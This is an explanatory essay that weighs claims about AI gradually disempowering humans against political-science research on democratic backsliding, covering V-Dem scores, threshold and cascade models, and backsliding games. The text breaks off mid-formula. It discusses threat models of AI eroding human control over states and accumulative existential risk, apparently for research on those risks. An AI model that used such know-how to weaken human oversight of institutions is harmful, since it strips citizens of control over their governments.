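# Gradual and Abrupt Democratic Decline as Evidence About AI and the Erosion of Institutions

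## The claim about AI and the terms needed to test it

Democratic backsliding is the state-led weakening of democratic institutions in a country that is a democracy when the process begins. It can happen overnight, as when soldiers seize a capital, or over a decade through new laws and appointments, most of them small. Political scientists have studied both kinds using case histories, country scores that go back to 1789, formal models and experiments with voters. Since 2024, several researchers who work on the risks of artificial intelligence have argued that AI could gradually weaken the public's control over government while elections, courts and parliaments continue to operate, until those institutions can no longer stop a government when someone needs them to. The decline they describe resembles the slow kind of backsliding.

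No society has gone through the whole process these researchers describe, so nobody can check the claim directly. The history of democratic decline offers an indirect check, because it can show whether institutions fail in this pattern when the cause is something other than AI, usually an ambitious politician. Whether AI would affect institutions the way politicians do is a separate question.

### Why governments answer to citizens

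*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument about the state. Its title refers to the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The paper gives two reasons why large institutions serve people. First, people deliberately steer institutions by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Second, institutions cannot run without people, so they have to keep them fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

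A government depends on people to work in the economy and the administration, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers. It also needs most people to obey most rules without constant policing. Citing the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, the paper argues that these needs pushed rulers towards institutions that respond to the public. For example, a state that wants skilled workers builds schools, and a state that wants a motivated army extends political rights. Even a dictatorship has to staff its security services with people, who may refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

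AI could reduce this dependence in the economy, the security forces and the legal system. If machines do most of the work, they also generate most of the tax revenue, and the government has less fiscal reason to keep citizens healthy and skilled. A government now cannot badly mistreat the population from which it recruits its security forces, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove both constraints. A state that can predict protests well enough might also stop them before they form. AI that drafts and interprets statutes, and perhaps decides cases, would displace the officials who now use their judgement to apply the law less strictly. It could also make the rules so complex that citizens need AI to use them.

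The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and little from taxing its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax take less part in politics, and that the ruler can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI output, repeats the comparison and names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. To support the argument about AI, an example must show a democracy that stopped depending on its citizens and then stopped responding to them. Of the three, only Venezuela could be such an example, because it had a working democracy. Saudi Arabia and Oman were not democracies before the oil money came, so at most they show that oil income can keep a state from becoming responsive.

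This could happen without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because rival states do, because it costs less than clerks, and because software, if its owners can control it, doesn't take bribes, build factions or act on conscience. At first, people might benefit from less crime and better public services. Politicians would still sign the laws, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing ones mean. The paper says democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful". Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They treat absolute disempowerment, in which the state disregards human needs altogether, as more extreme.

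Voters might fail to stop this even if they saw it coming, because a remedy in one part of society can do damage in another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI firms to pay everyone an income. Citizens are better off, but they now depend on payments from a government that no longer depends on their taxes, so leverage has shifted from citizens to the government. This is a serious point, but it shows only that one popular remedy has a political drawback, not that every remedy does. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think that intervention is still possible.

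Their account includes no one who sets out to weaken institutions. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) adds such a person and so comes closer to what political scientists usually study. In its model, an autocrat wins office and inherits the compliance checks that govern official action. The autocrat can break the rules openly or search for actions that pass every check and still weaken the limits on executive power. Each such action appears lawful, and the harm comes from their combined effect. The model assumes that codifying procedures in more detail never lowers the chance of finding such an action and may raise it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect democracy by writing more precise rules.

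### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual drift, while Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one that ends in collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), she observes that most writing on existential risks from AI, meaning risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover, imagines one abrupt event. She calls this the decisive hypothesis. In the standard illustration, a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms from AI build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

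Resilience here means the capacity to absorb a shock and correct course afterwards. In Kasirzadeh's mechanism, a local disturbance, such as a wave of fabricated videos or a burst of layoffs, spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the military. Disturbances from different sources meet and amplify one another. As damage accumulates, each new disturbance becomes more likely to add to the instability than to prompt a correction. Eventually the system reaches a critical threshold, where a small push causes a large and rapid change. She compares this to a glass shattering under rising pressure. Her political example is a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist it, and governments respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time.

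In a thought experiment set in 2040, AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has led people to censor themselves. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust created years earlier prevents any common response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

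The hypothesis is easier to judge if lost resilience and the threshold are considered separately. Lost resilience reduces the size of the shock that a society can survive. This reduction could be smooth, with a democracy becoming a little easier to topple every year without ever reaching a point where its behaviour changes abruptly. The threshold is the stronger claim that such a point exists. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where it lies and leaves that to other work. She also allows for temporary recoveries, drawing the path to collapse as a zigzag. Both choices are reasonable in a conceptual paper, but they make the hypothesis hard to contradict, since a decade of stability or improvement would not count against it.

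### Four predictions

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, treat permanent disempowerment as a chain. People hand consequential authority to AI systems, their own influence shrinks, the means of getting it back disappear, and the loss becomes permanent. They insist that each link needs its own evidence, because a society that has delegated a great deal may still be able to take it back. The same discipline suits the claim about democracy, which contains four predictions that could be true or false separately:

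1. Decline comes in small steps.
2. Formal procedures outlast their function.
3. Failure comes suddenly once damage passes a threshold.
4. Reversal is hard.

Both AI papers predict that the loss will come in small steps. Kulveit and colleagues expect it to come from many minor shifts, with no single breakthrough in AI. In *Backsliding*, a comparative study of sixteen countries, Haggard and Kaufman argue that gradualism is itself damaging because each breach of a norm makes the next one easier. They add that legally ambiguous moves disorient the public, which often recognises the pattern too late to respond. A record in which a few large moves did most of the damage would be evidence against the AI papers' prediction.

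The idea that institutions keep their form after losing their function comes mainly from Kulveit and colleagues, though research on elected autocrats contains a similar one. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) gives the example of a leader who fills a court with loyalists, often without breaking any written law. The court still sits and issues judgments, but it no longer restrains the leader. To test this prediction, a researcher has to measure what an institution does separately from whether it exists. Evidence that leaders generally close a parliament or court when they want to escape its restraint would contradict the prediction.

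Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis depends on sudden failure. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also describes a critical threshold, which society crosses when AI agents begin to disengage from the state on citizens' behalf. Officials then unite defensively, citizens give up or resist in a fragmented way, and each reaction intensifies the other. Kulveit and colleagues mention thresholds only in a list of open research questions. If the political record contained no thresholds, the accumulative hypothesis would lose much of its support, but Kulveit and colleagues' argument about labour, taxes and soldiers would be largely unaffected.

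The reasons for expecting a difficult reversal differ too. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible" because AI takes away the tools of recovery. A strike, a tax revolt or a mutiny works only against a government that needs workers, taxpayers or soldiers. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) says the point of no return comes when nobody can contest a decision any longer. For Kasirzadeh, recovery fails because so many systems break at once. A weaker prediction is hysteresis, a lag in recovery in which removing the pressure that caused a collapse is not enough to undo it.

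Political science starts from a more hopeful position. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, which set much of the field's vocabulary, Bermeo (2016) judged the backsliding of the time easier to reverse than the kinds common during the Cold War. The standards of proof also differ. A political dataset counts a country that regains its democracy after thirty years as a recovery. Such a case is evidence that decline is not permanent, but it does not show that reversal is easy. National histories can therefore show that reversal is slow, difficult or rare, but they cannot establish that it is impossible.

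### The vocabulary of decline

Nancy Bermeo's deliberately broad definition of backsliding covers the state-led weakening or removal of any institution that sustains an existing democracy, whoever leads it and however fast it happens. In Senegal between 2006 and 2008, for example, President Abdoulaye Wade curtailed the right to protest, tampered with the electoral calendar and created a new upper house dominated by presidential appointees.

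Executive aggrandizement is when an elected leader removes checks on their own power step by step, mostly through legal means. In Turkey in 2010, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which allowed the president to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 a new law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months, Bermeo reports, more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

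In a self-coup, a leader already in office suddenly seizes extra powers. Alberto Fujimori did this in Peru in 1992 by closing congress and suspending the constitution. The line between a self-coup and aggrandizement depends on legality as well as speed. In Ecuador in 2007, after 82 per cent of voters had approved the election of a constitutional assembly, President Rafael Correa persuaded that assembly to send the sitting congress into permanent recess and take over lawmaking. Both countries lost their elected congress, but Bermeo classes Correa's move as aggrandizement because he could claim a mandate from the voters.

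Democratic breakdown occurs when a country stops meeting the minimum standard for a democracy, however it got there. Thailand reached that point in May 2014, when the military took power without promising elections. Haggard and Kaufman use "erosion" for decline within a country that stays democratic and "reversion" for decline that ends in authoritarian rule. Either can happen through small legal steps.

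Democratic checks are the bodies and practices that can stop or remove a government: courts, the legislature, officials, the press, civil society and elections. For example, a constitutional court can strike down a president's decree. *Democracy in Trouble*, a comparison of countries where elected leaders tried to dismantle democracy, reports that these leaders often target the media, civil society and the judiciary early. Haggard and Kaufman emphasize the legislature, since a leader who lacks a compliant majority cannot rewrite the laws that protect the other checks.

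The definition of backsliding matters especially for testing the first prediction. Bermeo counts military coups as backsliding, while Haggard and Kaufman define it as incremental erosion by elected governments, which excludes coups and self-coups. Their definition makes sense for studying how elected leaders undermine democracy, but researchers cannot use a sample based on it to test whether decline is usually gradual, because the sample leaves out the abrupt cases.

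### What the Liberal Democracy Index measures

Much of the statistical evidence relies on the Liberal Democracy Index, from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which gives each country a yearly score from 0 to 1. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), its electoral component covers the quality of elections, voting rights, and freedom of expression, the media and association. Its liberal component covers the rule of law, civil liberties, and the limits that courts and the legislature place on the executive. The codebook entry for QoG's *Liberal democracy index*, which reproduces the V-Dem measure, calls this a "negative" view of power, meaning that it judges a democracy by the limits on its government. About half of V-Dem's underlying indicators are facts from documents such as constitutions. For the rest, according to V-Dem's *Varieties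 of Democracy Dataset*, typically five experts rate how institutions behave in practice, and a statistical model combines their ratings. These ratings allow the index, to some extent, to detect institutions that survive only on paper. In the United States, for instance, the measure of legislative constraints on the president fell by a third in 2025, although Congress continued to sit and the electoral scores held steady. This fits the prediction about forms and function, but it fits the prediction about small steps badly, since Nord and colleagues call the speed of the American decline unprecedented in modern history.

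### Four shapes of decline

Such a score can fall over time in several ways, and the AI claim implies only one of them. Suppose a country starts at 0.80. In a steady slide, it loses 0.02 a year and reaches 0.60 after a decade, and no step does unusual harm. In a slide to a threshold, it loses 0.02 a year for seven years, reaching 0.66, and then a step no bigger than the earlier ones lowers it to 0.35. The four predictions together imply this second pattern, provided that the score stays low after the pressure lifts.

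A third country sits at 0.80 for twenty years until a coup or an invasion drops it to 0.30. An outside shock caused the drop, rather than gradual erosion of its institutions. In other countries, decline begins but the score then levels off or climbs back. *Democracy in Trouble* attributes several of these cases to serious mistakes by the leaders themselves, including policy blunders that cost them office. In *Why do we need social singularity*, Petr Jedlička (2026) also raises the possibility of a halt, as his main objection to both AI papers. He argues that the feedback in their scenarios only ever makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce opposition, conflict and changes of mind, so a path may branch, reverse or jump.

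A sudden fall doesn't prove that a system crossed a threshold, because a large outside shock can produce a fall that looks almost identical on a graph that year. The difference is the size of the disturbance. A threshold is a good explanation if a routine court appointment brings down a system that had survived a dozen similar ones, but it isn't needed to explain why a parliament stops meeting when tanks surround it. Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040 doesn't separate these explanations well. Her hypothesis is that a modest disturbance can bring down a weakened society, but the trigger she chooses is a blackout across three continents, which might well wreck a healthy one. A convincing case would compare how weaker and stronger institutions fared after shocks of similar size.

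"Threshold" can also mean a cut-off on a measurement scale, which causes confusion. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (2026) borrows methods from engineering and counts a democracy as degraded once an indicator, such as one for electoral integrity, drops below a preset value. If the cut-off is 0.50, a country that goes from 0.51 to 0.49 is reclassified even though its politics may hardly have changed. The threshold in the AI claim is a causal one, a level of pressure or damage beyond which a small further change has a large effect. A country can cross a cut-off without being near a causal threshold.

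## Formal models of small steps and sudden loss

A causal threshold is easier to study in a model than in a country, because the modeller chooses all the assumptions and can change them one at a time. Three kinds of model are relevant to the four predictions: systems with two stable states, cascades in which people watch each other before acting, and games between a leader and the people who could stop the leader. In some of these models, democracy disappears almost completely without crossing a threshold.

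### A system with two stable states

A single equation is enough to produce both a threshold and hysteresis:

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the strength of a country's democratic checks, with zero as the midpoint between strong and weak, and dx/dt is how fast x changes. Outside conditions are represented by a, and they tend to strengthen the checks when a is positive and weaken them when it is negative. The term +x represents feedback. Strong checks reinforce each other, for instance when independent judges protect journalists and journalists report attempts to bully judges, while weak checks leave each other exposed. The term −x³ keeps x from rising or falling without limit.

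The system is at rest when dx/dt is zero. When a = 0, this happens at x = 1, 0 and −1. The states at 1 and −1 are stable because x returns to them after a small push. The state at 0 is a tipping point, since x rises to 1 if it starts just above 0 and falls to −1 if it starts just below. Lowering a shifts the positions of all three states.

| Outside conditions (a) | High state | Tipping point | Sudden loss needed to reach it | Low state |
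|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.67 | −1.09 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.45 | −1.13 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.11 | −1.15 |
| −0.39 | none | none | – | −1.16 |

As a falls from 0 to −0.38, the strength of the checks, x, declines from 1.00 to 0.63, which would look like an ordinary downward trend on a graph. Reducing a by another 0.01 removes the high state, and x drops to −1.16. The high state and the tipping point meet where 1 − 3x² = 0, at x ≈ 0.577. Substituting this value into the equation gives a ≈ −0.385.

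Restoring the earlier conditions doesn't restore the checks. If a returns to −0.38, x stays near −1.15, and if a returns to 0, x rises only to −1. The low state lasts until a passes about +0.385, when x jumps to about 1.15. Recovery is therefore possible, but it requires conditions considerably better than those under which the country was once a stable democracy, an effect called hysteresis.

The fourth column measures resilience. At a = 0 the checks survive any sudden loss smaller than 1.00, while at a = −0.38 a loss of 0.11 is enough to make them collapse. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis combines lost resilience with a threshold, and in this equation the two occur together because the feedback is strong. If the equation is written as dx/dt = a + bx − x³, where b is the strength of the feedback, the jumps occur at a = ±2(b/3)^1.5. Halving b from 1 to 0.5 moves them from ±0.385 to about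 ±0.136, so the country tips sooner but also recovers sooner. When b is zero or negative, each value of a has only one resting state, and lifting the pressure restores the checks. Some simulations of political polarization produce two stable states through similar feedback.

The algebra does not show that b is large in any real country. Evidence against the two-state model would include countries that recover as soon as the pressure lifts, or countries with different histories that converge once their circumstances are alike. Countries that stay near the middle of the scale for decades would also be hard to explain, because the equation has no stable state there. The test is hard to run because nobody can observe the value of a directly, so a defender of the model can always suppose that conditions changed.

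### Cascades among officials

The equation treats a country's checks as a single quantity, but a check usually works because particular people refuse to go along with something. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled such decisions for riots, strikes and leaving a boring lecture. Each person has a personal threshold, the number of others who must act before that person does. The result is a cascade, in which each person who acts can bring others to their thresholds. These personal thresholds differ from the threshold in the AI claim, which belongs to a whole society.

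Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people milling around in a square, works equally well with 100 officials who receive an unlawful order. One official who refuses alone is easier to dismiss than fifty who refuse together, so most wait to see what colleagues do. Suppose each official has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must refuse first, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99 with one official at each. The official at 0 refuses unprompted, which is enough for the official at 1. Those two refusals are enough for the official at 2, and so on until all 100 refuse.

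If the official with a threshold of 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, the official at 0 still refuses, but everyone else is waiting for at least two refusals and sees only one. The order goes through with 99 officials obeying. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so a survey of attitudes in the two offices would find practically no difference. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives an even starker case, a group in which everybody is eager to act but nobody ever does, because each has a threshold of 1 and nobody goes first.

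The example depends on an artificially even spread of thresholds, but Granovetter found a similar jump with a bell-shaped one. With 100 people and an average threshold of 25, the final number of participants rises slowly to about six as the thresholds become more spread out, then jumps to nearly 100 when their standard deviation passes about 12.2. As in the two-state equation, the jump happens because a stable outcome and a tipping point merge and vanish. If participants could also drop out, which Granovetter's basic model doesn't allow, the cascade would show hysteresis as well. Reducing the standard deviation to 12 would leave nearly everyone taking part, because each would see the others doing so.

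The economist Timur Kuran used cascades to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. Kuran (1989) notes that neither the CIA nor the KGB expected the Shah of Iran to fall, and that it surprised even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was directing the revolution from exile. *Now out of Never* (1991) explains the revolutions in Eastern Europe mainly by the gap between what people privately want and what they admit to wanting. East Europeans hid their dislike of their governments and so misled one another about the chances of an uprising. Once enough people lost their fear, open opposition could grow very quickly.

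Nobody can see beforehand how strong the resistance is, either in Kuran's cascades, which bring down dictatorships, or in the officials' cascade, which protects a democracy. A civil service that has carried out every doubtful order for ten years might be one refusal away from a revolt, or it might contain nobody willing to refuse first. Secrecy makes this worse, because when an official quietly drops an order, colleagues don't see another refusal. Replacing officials with AI systems that always obey would remove people from the chain.

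The knife-edge depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Under that assumption, Granovetter calculated that if groups of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, slightly more than half end up with no participants or just one. Macy and Evtushenko relaxed the assumption by giving each person a small chance of acting out of character, about 3 per cent on average. At Granovetter's critical point, only a quarter of the groups with exact thresholds reached nearly full participation. With the small errors, practically all of them did so within 25 rounds, because somebody eventually acted early and bridged the gap between thresholds.

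In these simulations, groups of 1,000 became predictable after only about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable after a hundred. The well-known fragility may therefore apply better to a court with nine judges than to a ministry with thousands of staff. But people in the simulations also have time to watch one another and face no punishment for moving first. A leader could stop a cascade by dismissing the first official within hours of their refusal.

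Granovetter says the model would be uninteresting if most people had thresholds of 0 or 100 per cent, because their behaviour wouldn't depend on others. Officials might refuse on legal principle, or obey, whatever their colleagues do. Thresholds are difficult to measure before anyone acts, but the order in which people acted gives a rough guide afterwards. David Dozier tried this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning, using 18 villages to predict the other five. Granovetter reports that the cascade model clearly outperformed standard methods when background facts explained more than half the variation in thresholds, and did worse when they explained less. A comparable test for officials would need a record of who refused and when.

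### Citizens who have to act together

Citizens face a related difficulty when a ruler violates their rights. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem, in which each citizen's best action depends on what the others will do. A constitution's existence does not ensure that officials obey it. Democracy is stable when officials have an interest in respecting its limits, as they do if they expect citizens to react together to violations.

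In an example with invented numbers, a ruler faces two groups of citizens and loses power only if both resist. A group loses 3 points if it loses its rights and 1 point if it resists. If the ruler attacks both groups and both resist, each loses 1 point and keeps its rights. If neither resists, each loses 3. A group that resists alone loses 4. Resisting together and giving in together are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each group expects the other to do.

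The ruler can improve the odds of success by attacking one group at a time. The group left alone would lose 1 by resisting and save nothing today, so it has a reason to stay out unless it expects to be next and to need help. Weingast emphasizes that citizens in such unequal positions find it hard to coordinate without a shared guide. A clear constitutional limit can serve as one if everybody knows it and knows that others know it. Dragu and Polborn (2021) apply similar reasoning to administrators whom a government asks to violate rights. They argue that publicizing human rights law can improve compliance even without stiffer penalties, because it changes what administrators expect their colleagues to do.

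The argument offers an explanation for Haggard and Kaufman's point, repeated in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), that small abuses divide and disorient a leader's opponents. Closing parliament is an unmistakable power grab, so everyone can assume that everyone else sees it as one. Changing the retirement age of judges might be a power grab or an ordinary reform, so even a citizen who recognizes a power grab can't count on others to see it the same way. If ambiguous violations provoked as much joint resistance as clear ones of similar importance, difficulty coordinating would be a poor explanation of why small steps succeed.

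### Why people who look ahead might still give way

Game models include a leader who chooses how far to go, unlike models of cascades and coordination problems. *Theories of Democratic Backsliding* (Grillo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) reduces a large group of these games to a common form with three players: the incumbent, the electorate and a "restrainer", such as a court or an opposition party. The incumbent proposes a change that weakens democracy. The restrainer can oppose the change at some loss to itself, and the change then fails with a certain probability. A successful change gives the incumbent more freedom over policy, a better chance of staying in office against the voters' wishes, or both. The voters then decide whether to keep supporting the incumbent.

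In a single round, the restrainer should oppose a change if the probability of stopping it, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds what the restrainer loses by opposing it. Suppose that losing all democratic checks would do a harm of 1, and that the restrainer loses 0.02 each time it opposes a change and succeeds half the time. If the leader tries to remove all the checks at once, opposition prevents an average harm of 0.5, far more than the restrainer loses. If the leader splits the attempt into fifty equal moves, each does a harm of 0.02, and opposing one prevents an average harm of only 0.01. No single move is then worth opposing, even though the fifty together remove all the checks.

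That arithmetic assumes that each fight is only over the current step. If stopping one step would end the whole campaign, opposing the first would be worth as much as opposing the single large grab. Small steps therefore don't automatically avoid resistance from people who can see where they lead. Luo and Przeworski (2019) take up this puzzle in *Democracy and Its Vulnerabilities*, asking why the people a gradual process will harm don't react in time.

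Voters in their model value democracy only because it lets them replace a bad leader with a better one. Each term, the incumbent can take another step that raises the chance of staying in power after losing the voters' support. The challenger changes from term to term and is sometimes exactly what voters want and sometimes an extremist. When an extremist is running, voters who want to protect democracy have to accept a worse government now to keep the ability to choose later.

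In Grillo and colleagues' version of the model, voters' ideal policy is 0, the extreme challenger's is −1, and voters' loss from a policy is the square of its distance from their ideal. Their loss is 0.04 a term under an incumbent at 0.2 and 1 under the extremist. Removing this incumbent therefore adds 0.96 to their loss now, while even a perfect successor would later reduce it by only 0.04 a term. Voters knowingly let such a popular leader entrench. Under an incumbent at 0.9 their loss is 0.81, so they have far more to gain from a better successor. Such an unpopular leader may expect to lose whatever happens, and then weakening democracy is the only way to stay in office. Luo and Przeworski call the two routes "populism" and "polarization". Democracy survives in the cases between these two, when voters are willing to punish a leader who weakens it and the leader still has something to gain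 from behaving well.

Both routes can end with a leader whom voters can hardly remove, even if no single step has an outsized effect. The failure may still look sudden from outside, because nobody finds out how well the leader can hold on to power without voters' support until that support is gone. If the leader's chance of surviving a lost election has gradually risen to 80 per cent, the public learns this only when it tries to vote the leader out. An institution can thus fail abruptly when people need it, as the AI papers predict, without any causal threshold. The difficulty of reversal in these models proves little, because the modellers assume that each new step preserves or increases the advantage already gained.

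The court in Howell, Shepsle and Wolton's *Executive Absolutism* (2020) has much more power to stop an executive than these voters do. The executive's authority over some area of policy runs from 0 to 1, and each period the executive can claim more. If the court approves, the new level becomes permanent, and if it refuses, authority stays at the old level forever. The court knows what the executive wants and would prefer limited authority in normal times, but the executive still ends up with full authority.

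The court approves small claims because it worries about emergencies. Suppose it would ideally set authority at 0.30 and the executive already has 0.40. The court's loss is the square of the difference, or 0.0100. Approving a claim of 0.41 raises this to 0.0121, an increase of 0.0021 in each normal period. Refusing would freeze authority at 0.40, and in a war or disaster that required full powers the court's loss would be 0.36. The executive can make the harm from a claim as small as it likes by asking for less, but the harm from permanently losing flexibility doesn't shrink in the same way, so there is always some claim small enough for the court to approve. Howell and colleagues prove that authority then approaches 1 with probability 1, provided that sufficiently extreme emergencies are possible, however rare.

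However, the court strikes down a demand for full authority unless the current emergency raises its preferred level by at least ((1 + a)/2 − k)/(1 − β), where a is existing authority, k is the court's ideal in normal times, and β is the weight it gives the next period relative to the present one. With a = 0.40, k = 0.30 and β = 0.5, the emergency must raise that level by at least 0.8. In the model, an executive who overreaches in normal times loses every future chance to expand, so executives hold back then and can make large gains in a crisis. The route to absolute power mixes small steps with large ones, and an outside event explains the large ones without any need for a threshold.

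Howell and colleagues tested how much their result depends on their assumptions. Adding elections between rival politicians prevents the result only if incumbents are at a strong disadvantage, because they then fear leaving new powers to a successor. Under a milder rule, where the court's refusal blocks only claims at least as large as the rejected one, the court still always approves something, but the executive is certain to gain full authority only if it is very patient or very impatient. If emergencies are less extreme, the executive's authority may stop growing before it reaches 1.

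The model's most important assumption is that courts never take back authority they have granted the executive. Howell and colleagues defend this as a fair description of American rulings on presidential power, but concede that if a court could reverse itself after the executive had gained full authority, absolutism would be ruled out by definition. The result would also change if powers lapsed when an emergency ended. The Roman Republic appointed dictators on such terms, usually for six months, and the practice lasted for centuries before Sulla abused it and Caesar had himself named dictator for life. If courts regularly withdrew powers they had once approved, that would be strong evidence against the model.

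### When a small step provokes resistance early

Suspicion can make voters punish even a modest reform. In a model by Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, which Grillo and colleagues describe, voters can't tell whether a leader is an ideologue who wants new policies or a closet autocrat who wants power. They accept institutional reforms up to a limit and remove any leader who goes further. The limit is lower when they think closet autocrats are common, and higher when they badly want policy change. A clever autocrat proposes what an ideologue would and stays just within the limit. Small steps are therefore safest for an autocrat in established democracies, where few people suspect their leaders. Wary voters are better protected against autocrats, but they also reject reforms they would have liked. Experiments with voters can test whether people make this trade-off.

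Retaliation can deter small steps as well. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine model two parties that take turns in office and could each tilt elections, for example by redrawing district boundaries. Both hold back because the first violation, whatever its size, would lead both to tilt elections permanently. The damage is permanent because the parties' strategies don't allow for forgiveness. Grillo and colleagues report that this restraint requires that neither party can gain very much by cheating and that both can cheat to a similar extent. A slight shift in either condition can make restraint unsustainable, so the model does contain a threshold.

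A public that is quick to resist isn't always an advantage. In Michael Miller's model, voters can't observe a power grab and rely on an opposition that sees imperfect signs of one. The opposition would take office if the incumbent fell, so it is tempted to raise false alarms. This temptation grows as voters become readier to mobilize, and an incumbent who expects to be accused anyway has less reason to refrain from a power grab. Edoardo Grillo and Carlo Prato describe a leader who deliberately provokes alarm by expanding executive power, then wins votes from relieved citizens by governing more moderately than they feared. This works best when voters care about democracy and aren't too polarized.

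Court appointments offer another possible test of Howell and colleagues' model. In the model, a judge who knows that a more compliant successor is coming becomes stricter, because any authority granted now will grow faster later. A leader who announces plans to pack a court should therefore meet more judicial resistance in the short run. If outgoing judges became more lenient instead, the model's central assumption that courts look ahead would be hard to defend.

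### From possible thresholds to real ones

The models show that ordinary, reasonable behaviour can produce a threshold when checks reinforce each other strongly enough, or when people's willingness to resist depends on whether others resist and the next person in the chain is missing. They also show that a democracy can be almost entirely lost without a threshold. A country that declined slowly for ten years and then failed at an election would fit the two-state equation, but it would also fit Luo and Przeworski's model, in which the leader's advantage accumulates. Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about what happens when pressure eases.

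The models can't supply that evidence, and they make competing predictions about it. In a model by Hollyer, Klašnja and Titiunik, a charismatic leader's party is less likely to restrain the leader, so popularity makes backsliding more likely. In Luo and Przeworski's model, backsliding is a danger when the leader is either very popular or very unpopular. Grillo and colleagues see no contradiction, since the models concern different defenders of democracy, but a researcher who chose the model after seeing the case could explain almost any result. Grillo and colleagues also avoid the word "erosion" because it suggests a process that nobody drives. Every game they review has a leader pursuing a goal, whereas the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require one.

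Of the 37 empirical papers Grillo and colleagues classified, 27 study voters and citizens, mostly with experiments, and ten study elite defenders of democracy such as courts, legislatures and parties. None of the ten cites a formal model of the kind of defender it studies. Models of judges and rival parties therefore have the least evidence behind them, although a court or legislature usually has a chance to block a leader's small steps long before the next election.

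## Polarization and whether it has a point of no return

In one of the games described above, voters knowingly keep a leader who is weakening democracy because the only alternative is an extremist. Polarization can put a whole country in that position, with each half of the electorate believing the other half's candidate is the extremist. Several researchers suspect that polarization has a tipping point, after which it persists even if its original causes fade. If they are right, polarization would be a plausible cause of both the sudden failure and the difficult reversal that the AI claim predicts.

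### How polarization harms democracy

*Toward a Theory of Pernicious Polarization and How It Harms Democracies* (McCoy and Somer, 2019) defines pernicious polarization as the division of a society into two mutually distrustful camps along a single line that overshadows all others. In most democracies, people's loyalties cut across one another, so two neighbours may vote differently but belong to the same church or union. Under pernicious polarization, these loyalties line up with the parties, and people may stop mixing with the other camp. The dividing line can be religion, citizenship or support for one person, as with Hugo Chávez in Venezuela.

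Suppose a government packs a court with loyalists. Its supporters could object by voting for the opposition, but they won't if they believe an opposition victory would threaten their way of life, which seems worse to them than a packed court. Opposition supporters reason the same way about violations by their own leaders, and each violation confirms the other camp's fears.

McCoy and Somer compared eleven countries and could not trace pernicious polarization to any one social division or type of constitution. It arose when politicians mobilized voters by demonizing their opponents, and the opponents either did the same or found no effective response. Power may then swing between the two camps amid gridlock, or a group new to power may dismantle checks to protect itself from a backlash. The old elite may also damage or overthrow democracy to regain control. But a crisis can also lead to democratic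 reform. Milder polarization has benefits too, since clear differences between parties help voters choose, and a divisive campaign can win representation for people who had none.

Somer and McCoy (2025), in *Affective polarization and democratic backsliding*, consider polarization especially likely to aid backsliding because backsliding happens gradually and under elected governments. McCoy, Press and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reducing Pernicious Polarization* that polarization is an equilibrium in which neither camp has an incentive to conciliate, which may make it hard to reverse. A politician who compromises risks losing the party's nomination to a more combative rival and has no assurance that the other side will reciprocate.

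### A simulated legislature

*Polarization and tipping points* (Macy, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a simulation to study whether polarization recedes when the conditions that produced it do. The simulation has 100 legislators, 50 in each of two parties, and each legislator has a position between −1 and +1 on each of ten issues. The starting positions are random and mostly moderate, so legislators' opinions are initially unrelated to their party. At each step, one legislator encounters another from either party and moves toward or away from that colleague's positions.

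The direction depends on the distance between the two:

D = βP + (1 − β)I

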